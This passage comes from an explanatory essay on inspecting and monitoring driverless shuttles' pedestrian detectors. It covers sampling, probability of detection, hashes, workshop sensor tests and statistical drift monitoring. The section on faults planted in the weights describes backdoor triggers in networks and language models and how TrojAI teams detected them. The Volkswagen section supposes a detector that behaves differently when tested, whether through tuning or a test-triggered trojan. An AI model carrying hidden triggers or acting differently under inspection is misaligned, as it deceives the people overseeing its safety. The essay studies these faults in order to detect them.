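|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 157,000 | 157,000 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 283,000 | 57,000 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 440,000 | 44,000 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 1,696,000 | 34,000 |

Reviewing 50 encounters per trip instead of 10 almost quadruples the total reviewing but reduces the number of trips needed by less than a quarter. Because the fleet makes over 2,000 trips a day, it is usually better to sample more trips and take a few encounters from each. Spreading the sample over several months also reduces the effect of any one unusual week.

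The correlation of 0.2 is invented, and it is high. Because misses are rare, it means that a detector that misses one person on a trip has about a 20% chance of missing any other given person on that trip. Dirt covering most of a lens could have this effect. If misses mostly come from unusual clothing or vehicles, the correlation may be nearer 0.01, and the design effect for 50 encounters would be about 1.5. The operator can estimate the correlation from a first batch of reviewed trips before deciding how many trips to sample.

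Encounters on different trips can also be related. One shuttle's trips all use the same camera bracket, and different shuttles passing the same school encounter the same children. The operator should therefore spread the sample over vehicles and places as well as trips.

### Rare situations

Wheelchair users at dusk make up 1 in 1,000 encounters, so a random sample of 157,000 encounters would include about 157 of them. If canopy riders make up 1 in 10,000, the sample would include about 16. If the detector misses 5% of canopy riders, reviewers would expect to find about one such miss, too few to recognise as a pattern.

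Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the population into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately. To get the overall miss rate, the reviewers then weight each group's rate by its share of encounters, as before. If they review 1,000 encounters with wheelchair users at dusk and find 50 misses, they know that group's miss rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. A simple random sample would need a million encounters to include that many with wheelchair users at dusk.

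Stratifying can also make the overall estimate more precise for the same work. The most efficient number to take from each group is proportional to

pᵢ√(mᵢ(1 − mᵢ))

where pᵢ is the group's share of encounters and mᵢ its miss rate. Wheelchair users at dusk have p = 0.001 and m = 0.05, while everybody else has a miss rate of about 0.5 in 10,000. The formula assigns 3% of the reviews to the wheelchair users, 30 times their share of encounters. For the same precision, the operator then needs only a little over half as many reviews as with a simple random sample.

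The gain depends on knowing each group's share of encounters and roughly knowing the miss rates beforehand. If the number of canopy riders has doubled since the last count, the weights are wrong and so is the estimated overall miss rate. The operator also has to sort encounters into groups without relying on the detector under test. Time of day, weather records and maps allow some of this sorting. They can show that an encounter happened at dusk near a rehabilitation clinic, for example, but not who was in the road.

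A new kind of road user has no stratum until somebody defines one, so the operator should always draw part of the sample purely at random, with an "other" category, even when that part is the least efficient.

### Logs that leave out the misses

Driverless vehicles collect far more video than their operators can store, so the software has to choose what to keep. If each shuttle saves a clip only when its detector reports a person, the log will contain only people the detector noticed. Reviewers could then find no misses in 157,000 clips and still not know how often the detector misses people.

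More triggers reduce the bias but do not remove it. Suppose the shuttles also save a clip when lidar makes them brake for something the camera did not report, and that this happens in half of all misses. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, the rate estimated from the log would be 1.5 in 10,000, which is within the limit. A larger log would make this estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

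The operator can avoid this by saving clips at random times, regardless of what the software reported. However, a slow walker who is visible for 20 seconds is four times as likely to be in view at a random moment as a cyclist who passes in five, so the sample would contain too many people who move slowly. Reviewers can correct for this by counting only encounters that begin during the clip.

Triggered clips are still useful because hard braking and disagreements between sensors can point to faults. Reviewers can combine them with random clips if they know each encounter's chance of being saved. If the shuttle saves every encounter with hard braking and a random 1 in 100 of the others, each randomly saved encounter has to count 100 times in the estimate. A single miss among these changes the result a great deal, so the random sample has to be large even though most of its clips show nothing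 unusual.

### The cost of labelling

Reviewers have to decide who was in each clip, and they can't skip the stretches where the detector reported nobody, because those contain the people it missed. At one encounter per mile and 20 mph, they would need to watch about 7,850 hours of driving to find 157,000 encounters, which is a year's work for four or five people. If each trip supplied 50 encounters with a correlation of 0.2, the sample would have to be larger, and reviewing it would take about 50 people a full year.

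A second, larger network can reduce the reviewers' work by searching the recordings for people after the trip, when speed does not matter. Reviewers then concentrate on the clips where its results differ from those of the shuttle's detector. But if the two networks were trained on similar images, they may miss the same canopy riders, and those clips would not reach the reviewers. Reviewers should therefore also watch a random sample of the footage in which neither network found anyone.

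Labelling errors matter when miss rates are this low. If reviewers wrongly record a miss in 1 encounter in 10,000, a detector that performs as it did at release will appear to be at its limit. A second reviewer can easily correct this by checking every apparent miss, since there will be only a few dozen. Finding people whom both the detector and the first reviewer overlooked takes much more work, because they could be anywhere in the footage. Fahey notes that a sample may be more accurate than a full inspection. That could be true here, since tired reviewers who watch too much footage will overlook people.

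### Enlarging the sample after a miss

The Browns Ferry rules carry over to encounters if "type" means the kind of situation. Suppose reviewers find that the detector missed a canopy rider. Testing more shuttles would be pointless, and drawing another 10% of encounters at random would turn up few canopy riders. Reviewers would instead search the recordings for every canopy rider and count how many the detector missed, which is equivalent to testing every snubber of the same type.

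The reviewers should keep this second sample separate from the first. They chose it because of a miss, so adding it to the random encounters would overstate the overall miss rate. The second sample measures the miss rate for canopy riders, which the operator can then weight by their share of encounters. Three misses among 60 canopy riders would give an estimate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. At 14%, the fleet would reach its limit when canopy riders made up only 0.07% of encounters, about a third of the share calculated for 5%.

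## What an inspection can and cannot detect

Every sampling plan assumes that the examiner will recognise a defect, which is premise 4 of the inspection argument. Reviewers, for example, can count only the missed canopy riders they notice. Engineers who inspect metal for cracks have measured how often examiners recognise them, and the shuttle operator can ask the same question about each method of examining the pedestrian detector.

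### Probability of detection

Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws without damaging the part, for example with ultrasound. The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size that is present. To measure it, engineers prepare specimens with cracks of known sizes, mix in some sound ones, and have inspectors examine them all without knowing which are which. They then fit a curve to the hits and misses, often of the form

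ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = α + β ln a

where a is the size of the crack, and α and β are constants. Suppose a trial gives α = 0 and β = 3.17, with a in millimetres. The inspectors then find 10% of cracks of 0.5 mm, 50% of those of 1 mm, 90% at 2 mm and 99% at 4 mm.

A curve fitted to a limited number of specimens is uncertain, so engineers also calculate a lower 95% confidence bound for it. The crack size at which this bound reaches 90% is the "90/95" flaw size. In this example it might be 2.6 mm, compared with 2 mm on the fitted curve. Engineers plan inspections around the 90/95 size instead of the smallest crack ever found, because safety depends on the largest crack an inspector might miss.

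The uncracked specimens are included to measure false alarms. An inspector who declared every specimen cracked would have a probability of detection (POD) of 100%, but the results would not distinguish cracked specimens from uncracked ones.

### Finding 29 flaws out of 29

A quicker trial uses a single crack size. The inspector examines 29 specimens, each with one 2 mm crack, and has to find every crack. This applies the zero-defect sampling formula to the inspector instead of the parts. An inspector with a POD of 90% would have a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of a perfect score. The trial needs 46 specimens if the rules allow one miss, and 61 if they allow two.

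Good inspectors often fail this trial, because someone who finds 95% of such cracks has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. A pass applies only to that crack size, that kind of part and the conditions of the trial. An inspector may do worse at the end of a night shift, after months without seeing a crack, than in a trial full of cracks.

The 29 cracks must also be different from one another, because finding the same crack 29 times shows only that this crack is easy to see.

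### Flaw size in a neural network

For a fault in the pedestrian detector, the closest equivalent to length is the share of all encounters that the fault turns into misses. This is the affected group's share of encounters, p, multiplied by the detector's miss rate for that group, m. If canopy riders make up 1 in 10,000 encounters and the detector misses 5% of them, the size of the fault is 1 in 200,000.

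Suppose reviewers check 157,000 random encounters, as in the earlier sampling plan, and recognise a fault once they have seen three misses of the same kind. If the encounters are independent, the expected number of such misses is λ = 157,000pm, and

POD = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2)

| Share of encounters lost to the fault | Expected misses in the sample | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | under 0.1% |
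| 1 in 200,000 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 | 21% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 5.2 | 89% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 7.9 | 98% |

The reviewers would almost certainly recognise the fault if the detector missed half of the canopy riders (1 in 20,000), and would almost certainly overlook it if the detector missed 5% of them.

A longer crack is both easier to find and more dangerous, but a detector fault that is hard to find can still be very dangerous to some people. A detector that fails in only 1 encounter in a million may miss every person who uses a hand-pedalled tricycle. The failure rate can also rise without any change to the detector, if more people buy these tricycles.

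Engineers also lack test specimens for learned components. They can cut a notch of known depth into a steel plate, but they have no standard way to create a gap of known size in what a network detects. For a single condition such as haze, they can use its severity as the flaw size, as Vardal and colleagues did with road signs.

### Artificial targets in the workshop

Inspections are easier to validate for sensors than for learned components, because a technician can misalign a camera by a known angle and see whether the inspection detects it. Many countries already require periodic car inspections, and Rohde & Schwarz's *ADAS periodic technical inspection* proposes extending them to driver assistance and automated driving. It lists four steps: a visual check for damage to sensors and bumpers, a software check, a static test with simulated radar signals, and an effectiveness test. Rohde &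 Schwarz makes test equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Its *ADAS testing during periodic technical inspection* describes how the company showed its own radar tester at a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations in Geneva, which the UN organised with the inspection company DEKRA.

A radar target simulator receives the vehicle's radar signal and sends it back after a delay. To imitate an object 30 metres away, it delays the signal by 200 nanoseconds, the time the signal would need to travel there and back. To imitate an object approaching at 10 metres per second, it raises the frequency of a 77 GHz signal by about 5 kHz. The inspector compares the distance and speed that the vehicle reports with the simulated ones. This can expose a radar that is dead or measures distance wrongly. If the inspector knows exactly where the simulator stands, it can also expose a radar that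 points the wrong way.

A test that uses a strong simulated echo could miss a radar's loss of sensitivity, which is the damage that matters most. In the NHTSA tests, layers over the radar weakened the echo more than they shifted the measured position. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a layer that absorbs half the signal on the way out and half on the way back shortens the radar's range by 29%. A radar that could detect a pedestrian at 80 metres would then detect one only within 57 metres, but it would still pass a test with a highly reflective target at 30 metres. The inspector should therefore weaken the echo in steps until the radar no longer detects it, and compare that point with the value at release.

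Cameras can be tested in a similar way. In *Testing and Validation of the Vehicle Front Camera Verification Method*, Langer, Bauder and colleagues (2024) consider checking a front camera by external stimulation, which means giving it a known input from outside the vehicle. They argue that current inspections and self-diagnostics must change to ensure that such sensors work. Self-diagnosis alone can be slow, as with the production car that took about 15 minutes to report its covered radar.

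An operator can use the 29-specimen trial to evaluate a workshop test. Technicians would misalign 29 cameras by 0.7°, in various directions and on various shuttles, mix in some correctly aligned ones, and see whether the test detects all 29 misaligned cameras. A buyer should ask the maker of the test equipment for results from such a trial.

A pass provides little information about the network behind the camera. If the target is a dummy pedestrian, the test covers everything from the lens to the detector's report, but only for one easy encounter with a standing figure under depot lights, so it provides no evidence about canopy riders.

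### Hashes

The best checksum for the shuttle's weights is a cryptographic hash, which is designed so that nobody can, in practice, construct a different file with the same value. SHA-256, a widely used hash, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit in a file of a billion weights changes about half the bits in the hash. The POD for a damaged or outdated file is therefore practically 100%, however small the difference.

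A matching hash shows that the shuttle has the approved weights only if the technician can trust whatever calculates the hash. Tampered software on the shuttle could report the expected number without reading the file, so the technician should copy the file and hash it on a separate computer. The hash must also cover more than the weights. A detector usually reports a person only if its confidence score exceeds a threshold. If somebody raised that threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 in a settings file, the shuttle would miss more people even with the approved weights.

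A mismatch with the approved file does not prove that the detector has got worse. An engineer can swap two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, and get a different file that does the same job. The operator should still take the shuttle out of service, because nobody has approved the changed file.

For any fault that was already in the file at release, the POD is zero.

### Known-answer tests and the repeated release test

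The shuttle's start-up check on 1,000 stored images is a known-answer test. The detector's output depends only on the image and the weights. Since neither has changed, a working computer must produce the same output as at release. Unlike a hash of the stored file, the test can also reveal an error in the copy of the weights in memory.

Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding then changes the last digits, so two correct runs may not match exactly. Engineers can force a fixed order or allow a small tolerance, but the tolerance will also let through some small real errors.

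Repeating the whole release test every year would not reveal a rise in the detector's miss rate on the street. Suppose the test contained 200,000 recorded encounters and the detector missed 20. In year five, it will miss the same 20. The operator could report a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for five years running while canopy riders pushed the true rate on the street above 4 in 10,000.

Repeated passes on the same encounters are not independent evidence, because every repeat gives the same result as the first. A bad detector with a 90% chance of passing the release test once would also have a 90% chance of passing it 29 times. If each test used fresh encounters, the detector would pass all 29 only 4.7% of the time.

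Repeating the test does help check the processor, because a faulty processor may make errors only occasionally. If it corrupts 1 image in 1,000, a start-up test with 1,000 images has a 63% chance of catching it, and a few more start-ups will almost certainly catch it. But Zheng and colleagues found GPUs that made errors in only about one replay in 100 million. If one image counts as one replay, each start-up would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing such a processor. Changing the stored images from time to time would also help, because some faults appear only when the processor computes with certain numbers.

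### New encounters and the people who label them

Only new encounters can test whether a model's learned weights suit current street conditions. The reviewers who label those encounters also have a probability of detection (POD), so they can miss errors.

The operator can measure what share of the detector's misses reviewers catch by slipping clips of pedestrians the detector is known to have missed into their work. If reviewers catch all of 29 different clips, they probably find at least 90% of the detector's misses. This share can change the verdict under the plan with 157,000 encounters, which accepts the detector if it has no more than 22 misses. If reviewers find 21 misses but are known to catch only 90%, the best estimate of the total is 23, which is over the limit.

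Staged encounters are an easier way to test a suspicion. A technician could put a dummy on a canopy scooter and move it across a test track in front of a shuttle 29 times, from different angles and in different light. A detector that misses half of all canopy riders has practically no chance of detecting the dummy every time, but one that misses 5% would do so in 23% of such tests. To show that a detector misses at most 5%, the technician would need 59 detections out of 59. Staged encounters can therefore reveal large faults in detecting groups that somebody has thought of, but checking a limit of 2 misses in 10,000 would take roughly 15,000 encounters, which nobody would stage.

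Engineers also can't reuse a labelled test set after retraining the detector on the people it missed in that set. The new version has been fitted to those answers, so the next inspection needs labelled examples from other encounters.

### Proofs about bounded changes

Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a defined set, so it does not depend on a sample. Consider one neuron with two inputs:

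y = max(0, 2a − b + 0.5)

Suppose y = 2a − b + 0.5. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, then y must be between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. A verification program can calculate such ranges through a whole network. It might start with one picture of a pedestrian and let every pixel vary by 2%. If the lowest possible score for "person" is still above the threshold, the detector reports that pedestrian in every altered picture.

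Range arithmetic is often too cautious. If x is between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Over many layers, such errors can widen the ranges until the program can neither prove nor disprove the property. Exact methods avoid this problem, but the computation they need can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A well-known success involved ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid each other. Its networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each, whereas a network that takes a one-megapixel colour image has three million inputs.

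A proof has the same limitation as the repeated release test when used as an in-service inspection. It concerns the frozen weights, so repeating it in year five would give the same result. Engineers should do the proof before release, on the version of the file that the shuttle will run.

A proof can still help the depot by providing a limit to measure against. If the detector provably tolerates a 2% change in every pixel for a set of test pictures, a technician can check whether an ageing lens keeps its distortion within that limit. But a picture of a canopy scooter rider differs from a picture of a pedestrian by more than the limit allows, and nobody knows how to describe all possible pictures of canopy riders as ranges of pixel values.

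### Faults planted in the weights

Someone who trains or supplies a network can also plant a trojan, or backdoor, which is a fault that stays inactive until a trigger appears, such as a particular sticker on a stop sign. A test set without the trigger will not expose the fault. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to find trojans by examining finished networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results.

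TrojAI is the closest thing to a POD trial for examining weights. The US standards institute, NIST, produced clean and trojaned networks, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. NIST then ran the programs on networks the teams had not seen.

The teams used two main methods. In weight analysis, a program calculates statistics from the weights, such as their spread, and a classifier trained on known clean and trojaned networks checks them for anomalies. In trigger inversion, a program searches for an input pattern that would make the network misbehave as a trigger does. The table gives results for two rounds on object detectors, the kind of network in the shuttles. The score is the AUC, the chance that the program rates a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5.

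| Method | August 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the weights | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Weight statistics | – | 0.75 |
| Statistics of wrong classifications on inputs with triggers | – | 0.76 |
| Trigger inversion | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The same linear method's performance fell from excellent to little better than guessing in the next round on object detectors. One team suspected that the more varied triggers in that round had not changed the weights in a consistent way. Trigger inversion performed much better, but it takes a lot of computation and assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same.

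Control networks were easier to inspect, though the ones tested steered an agent through Lavaworld, a simulated world much simpler than a street. In two rounds, trigger inversion scored 1.00 both times, and weight statistics scored 0.99 and 0.95.

Even a detector that scored 0.93 would give an inspector many false alarms. It could find 80% of trojaned networks while flagging 10% of clean ones. If 1 in 100 networks had a trojan, an inspector who used it to examine 1,000 would flag eight of the ten trojaned networks and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so about 93% of the alarms would be false.

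The method also needs many example networks to train its classifier. The February 2023 data set contained 121, but a shuttle manufacturer has one detector and would have to train many more, some with planted faults. The resulting classifier might not suit the detector's next version. Reese and colleagues found that detection programs easily adapted too closely to the networks of one round and were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate. Weight analysis also got worse as networks got larger. Storing weights at lower precision, as vehicle computers often do, can create false signs of a trojan or hide real ones.

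Detection programs had mixed results on weaker trojans in language models, which work only some of the time. In a question-answering round, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. In a later round, the four best programs all scored a perfect 1.00 on strong trojans, but their scores on weaker ones varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. That comparison used only 12 models.

Unlike all of these, the canopy scooter problem was not planted. It comes from something missing in the training images, so there may be no unusual pattern in the weights to find. TrojAI did find unplanned faults of another kind. Some clean networks had learned false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and the programs flagged them as trojaned. These counted as false alarms in the trial, but a safety inspector might value finding them more than finding trojans, since the bear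 detector that depended on snow had the same kind of fault.

An inspection that finds no problem is still weak evidence that there is none. Reese and colleagues report that trying to remove a known trojan can reduce the threat but does not make it certain that the network is clean.

### Looking at what the network represents

Interpretability research goes beyond statistics of a network's weights and tries to explain what happens inside it. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the first one's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, one feature would correspond to a trojan's trigger. In TrojAI, researchers had difficulty isolating such a feature without labelled examples to guide the search.

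Another tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. Reese and colleagues report that probes could detect trojan behaviour in language models, often working best in the early to middle layers. The results depended strongly on how the trojan's intended output was inserted during training.

Both tools work best when the engineer already has examples of the fault. With pictures of canopy riders, an engineer could probe whether the detector's middle layers distinguish them from parked carts. The result could explain why the detector misses the riders and help with a repair, but running the detector on the same pictures would already have shown that it misses them.

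To certify that a perception network has no other gaps, engineers would need a complete account of what it can represent and how its later layers use each feature. For a control network, they would also need to know which situations its actions could lead to. TrojAI produced no such certificate, and the National Academies committee considered it impossible to inspect a large network for gaps this way.

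### Volkswagen's test recognition

An inspection can also fail because the machine behaves differently during the inspection. Regulators traditionally measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with its wheels on rollers and a driver following a fixed speed schedule. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

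The laboratory test had a probability of detection (POD) of zero for this flaw, no matter how accurate its instruments were or how many cars it tested. A hash check would also have missed it, because the software matched what Volkswagen had released. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

A learned component can do something similar without anyone intending it. If a manufacturer keeps adjusting the shuttle's detector until it reports the dummy on the depot wall, the detector may come to respond more reliably to that dummy, or to the depot's lighting, than to people. Someone could also cause this deliberately by planting a trojan that is triggered by some feature of the test. The operator can look for both problems by staging the same encounters in the depot and, unannounced, on the route. A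 large difference between the results would show that the depot test is a poor predictor of how the detector performs on the street.

### Tesla's degraded camera view

Volkswagen's cars could detect when they were being inspected. The Tesla case concerns whether cars can detect when their own cameras' view is impaired. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to move away from radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

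Four reported crashes prompted NHTSA to open an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first phase in March 2026 and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla began to develop an update in June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

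None of the workshop examinations is likely to find this fault. The glare or dust occurs on the road, so in the depot the lens may be clean, the camera correctly aimed and the file unchanged. The software also has to assess visibility using the same cameras that the glare or dust has impaired.

Nine crashes do not give a probability of detection, because they do not show how often the system met glare and warned the driver in time. Tesla described limitations in its data and labels that prevented a uniform search for such crashes, and NHTSA believes that this could have made the count too low.

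NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requests the missing counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the visibility software. True positives divided by all cases of poor visibility would give the POD, and false positives divided by all cases of good visibility would give the false alarm rate. NHTSA also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contained, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. It further asks about changes that Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking, and how many more detections the system missed as a result.

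When NHTSA (2026) opened the current phase, an engineering analysis, it included in its test whether the driver gets the alert early enough to respond. The same standard would apply to the shuttles. A shuttle travelling at 25 mph needs 21 metres to stop and, without braking, covers that distance in 1.9 seconds. If its software detects glare only one second before the shuttle would reach a pedestrian, the shuttle can't stop in time, and an inspector should record a miss.

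Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing, with an estimated 3.2 million vehicles in scope.

A shuttle operator could measure the same figures before relying on such software. Technicians would drive shuttles on a closed track towards a low sun, through artificial fog and with hazed covers over the lens, each at several levels of severity, and record whether each shuttle slowed in time. Runs in clear conditions between these tests would give the false alarm rate. The results would produce a POD curve based on severity instead of crack length, covering only the conditions the technicians had thought to include.

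## Inspection intervals and continuous monitoring

Premise 5 of the inspection argument is that the inspection happens before the flaw becomes dangerous. Even a method that finds nearly every flaw doesn't help if a flaw appears and becomes dangerous between two inspections. Engineers therefore estimate how long a flaw takes to grow from a size that inspectors can reliably find to a size that makes the part unsafe, and schedule several inspections within that time.

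### Three chances to find a crack

The crack in the airliner's skin grows by Paris's law and takes about 12,000 flights to get from 2 mm to the unsafe size of 40 mm. An airline that inspects the panel every 4,000 flights has three chances to find it. If each inspection has an independent 90% chance of finding the crack, inspectors will miss it all three times in 1 case in 1,000 (0.1³). If the airline inspected every 6,000 flights, they would have two chances and miss 1 crack in 100.

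The number of chances to find the crack depends on the estimate of 12,000 flights. In the earlier calculation, 10% more stress cut the time to about 8,200 flights, leaving time for only two inspections. If the crack reaches 2 mm just after a visit, it will also be about 38 mm long by the third inspection. But a crack gets easier to find as it grows. By the detection curve in the previous section, inspectors would find 97% of such cracks at the first visit and over 99% at the second, so assuming a constant 90% is cautious.

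The assumption that visits are independent is more doubtful. Suppose 5% of cracks start under a bracket that the probe can't reach, and inspectors find 94.7% of the others at each visit. The average detection rate is still 90%, but inspectors would miss about 50 cracks in 1,000 at all three visits, rather than 1 in 1,000. Doubling the number of visits would barely help, because nearly all of the 50 are under the bracket. The airline would do better to change something between visits, such as the inspector, the instrument or the side of the panel they inspect.

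### Failures that stay hidden until a test

A part that mostly stands idle can fail without any growing flaw. Suppose each shuttle has a backup brake circuit that acts only if the main computer fails, and that it fails at a rate λ of one in a million per hour. Technicians run a proof test every T hours. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT, and the failure happens on average halfway through, so it stays hidden for T/2. The share of time for which the circuit is dead, its average unavailability, is therefore

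U ≈ λT/2

With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and U is 0.0044, so at any moment about four of the 1,000 shuttles have no working backup, and nobody knows which ones.

The formula assumes that the test exposes every failure. If the technicians trigger the circuit while the shuttle stands still, they may not find out whether it can stop the shuttle at 25 mph. If the test covers only a share c of failures, the others stay hidden for the rest of the circuit's life, L:

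U ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

For 90% coverage and a ten-year life, this gives an unavailability of 0.0039 + 0.0044, or about 0.0083. The 10% of failures that the test doesn't cover account for more than half of that total. Running the same test every month would lower the total only to 0.0047, still slightly worse than a complete test once a year.

### Changes that give no warning

Canopy scooters become common gradually, so the operator has months of warning, but the road workers' new uniforms raise the miss rate to about 3.5 in 10,000 in one day. That fault becomes detectable and dangerous on the same morning, so no inspection interval is short enough to satisfy premise 5.

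The operator can only reduce the time before somebody notices. With yearly inspections, that time averages six months, by the same reasoning as for the brake circuit. The fleet has about 110,000 encounters a day, so the uniforms cause about 27 additional misses a day, or about 5,000 in six months. Reducing that number is the main argument for monitoring continuously, but the operator then needs a rule for when the evidence justifies an alarm.

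### Wald's sequential test

The sampling plan for the shuttles fixed the number of encounters, 157,000, in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that lets reviewers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each encounter, they calculate how many times more likely the results so far would be at a miss rate of 2 in 10,000 than at 1 in 10,000:

ratio = (p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − k)

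Here p₀ is 1 in 10,000, p₁ is 2 in 10,000, n is the number of encounters and k is the number of misses. The ratio starts at 1. Each miss doubles it, and every roughly 6,930 encounters without a miss halve it. To keep both risks at 5%, the reviewers reject the detector if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and accept it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

They can therefore accept after about 29,400 encounters without a miss, and each miss raises that number by about 6,900. They reject if the fifth miss comes within about 5,200 encounters, or the tenth within about 39,900.

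Testing a detector that still performs as it did at release takes about 86,000 encounters on average, which cuts the reviewers' work from 7,850 hours of video to about 4,300. Testing one at the limit takes about 69,000. Detectors between the two rates take longest, up to about 125,000 encounters on average, and a single test can run past 157,000. Like the fixed plan, the test assumes that encounters are independent, so reviewers still have to draw them from many trips.

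### Checking every day

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but conditions on the street may change the next day. Repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and uses new data, the operator of a good detector has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Anytime-valid tests avoid this and can be understood as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly that. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check the gambler's money every day for years and raise an alarm at $20, with a total false-alarm chance of at most 5%. Wald's ratio is one such bet, in which the money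 doubles at each miss.

But a gambler who has lost for three years has almost no money left when the uniforms change, and would need a long run of misses to recover. One remedy is to top the money up to $1 whenever it falls below that. The 5% guarantee then no longer holds, and the operator has to accept an occasional false alarm. If reviewers spread the usual 157,000 encounters over the year, at 430 a day, the top-up would let them detect the change in uniforms after about seven weeks on average. If nothing changed, false alarms would occur about once every four years.

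Conformal test martingales apply the same betting game to images instead of misses. *WATCH* (2025), which proposes a version of them, describes the standard kind as a continual test of whether data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A program gives each new image a strangeness score and ranks it among all the scores so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets on strange images, for example by multiplying the money by 0.5/√p, where p is the share of scores at least as strange. An image in the strangest 1% multiplies the money by at least 5, while a very ordinary one roughly halves it.

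This test needs no labels, but it reacts to any change in the images, including the first snow of winter. Consecutive video frames also aren't exchangeable, since a shuttle that enters a tunnel records many dark frames in a row. The operator would have to draw images at random from many trips.

### Detecting harm with few labels or none

The operator mainly wants an alarm for changes that cause misses. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a method should detect harmful shifts, ignore benign ones and allow continuous checking without increasing false alarms. Their tests raise an alarm when the error in service is clearly above the error at release plus a tolerance. The tests need at least some correct labels, though these may arrive late.

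Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels. A second model labels most of the data, and people label a small random sample. The estimated error is

error by the second model's labels + (true error − error by the second model's labels, both on the human-labelled sample)

The term in brackets corrects the second model's bias. If the second model finds 1.2 misses in 10,000 encounters, and the human-labelled sample shows that it undercounts by 0.5, the estimate is 1.7. With this correction, the estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, and a better model only makes the estimate more precise.

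Zhang and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, adding more and more noise to the images. At each step, the monitor received one image with a correct label and 15 images without one. The true error crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A method without any correct labels never raised an alarm during the test.

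The saving was therefore 40 steps out of a delay of 200, with a permitted false alarm probability of 25%, compared with 5% in the shuttle examples. The shuttle's operator would also need far more labels, because even with the miss rate at its limit, 760 labelled encounters would contain only about 0.15 misses on average.

Both methods track the average error since deployment, which makes them slow to detect a rise in errors after a long good record. If the shuttles spent three years at 1 miss in 10,000 and then jumped to 3.5 in 10,000, the average would take another two years to reach 2 in 10,000. The operator could restart the average every few months and divide the permitted false alarm probability among the restarts.

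*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to monitor a deployed model without labelled data from service. A second model is trained to estimate the deployed model's error on each input, and labelled data from before deployment is used to set a threshold above which the error is probably large. In service, the method raises an alarm when the share of inputs above the threshold rises too far. The second model doesn't need to predict the size of each error accurately, as long as it ranks most large errors above small ones.

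In tests on tabular data such as house prices and bicycle hire, where the researchers created the shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from different American states and years, it detected 48%, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that inputs with high estimated error but low true error do not become more common in service. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. Zhang and colleagues object that such assumptions are difficult to validate, and an operator without labels cannot check them in service.

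Canopy riders would be a hard case because nobody had labelled pictures of them when the shuttle's detector was released. Amoukou and colleagues created their shifts by removing groups from the first model's training data, but the second model apparently still had labelled examples of those groups.

### Unusual images and dangerous images

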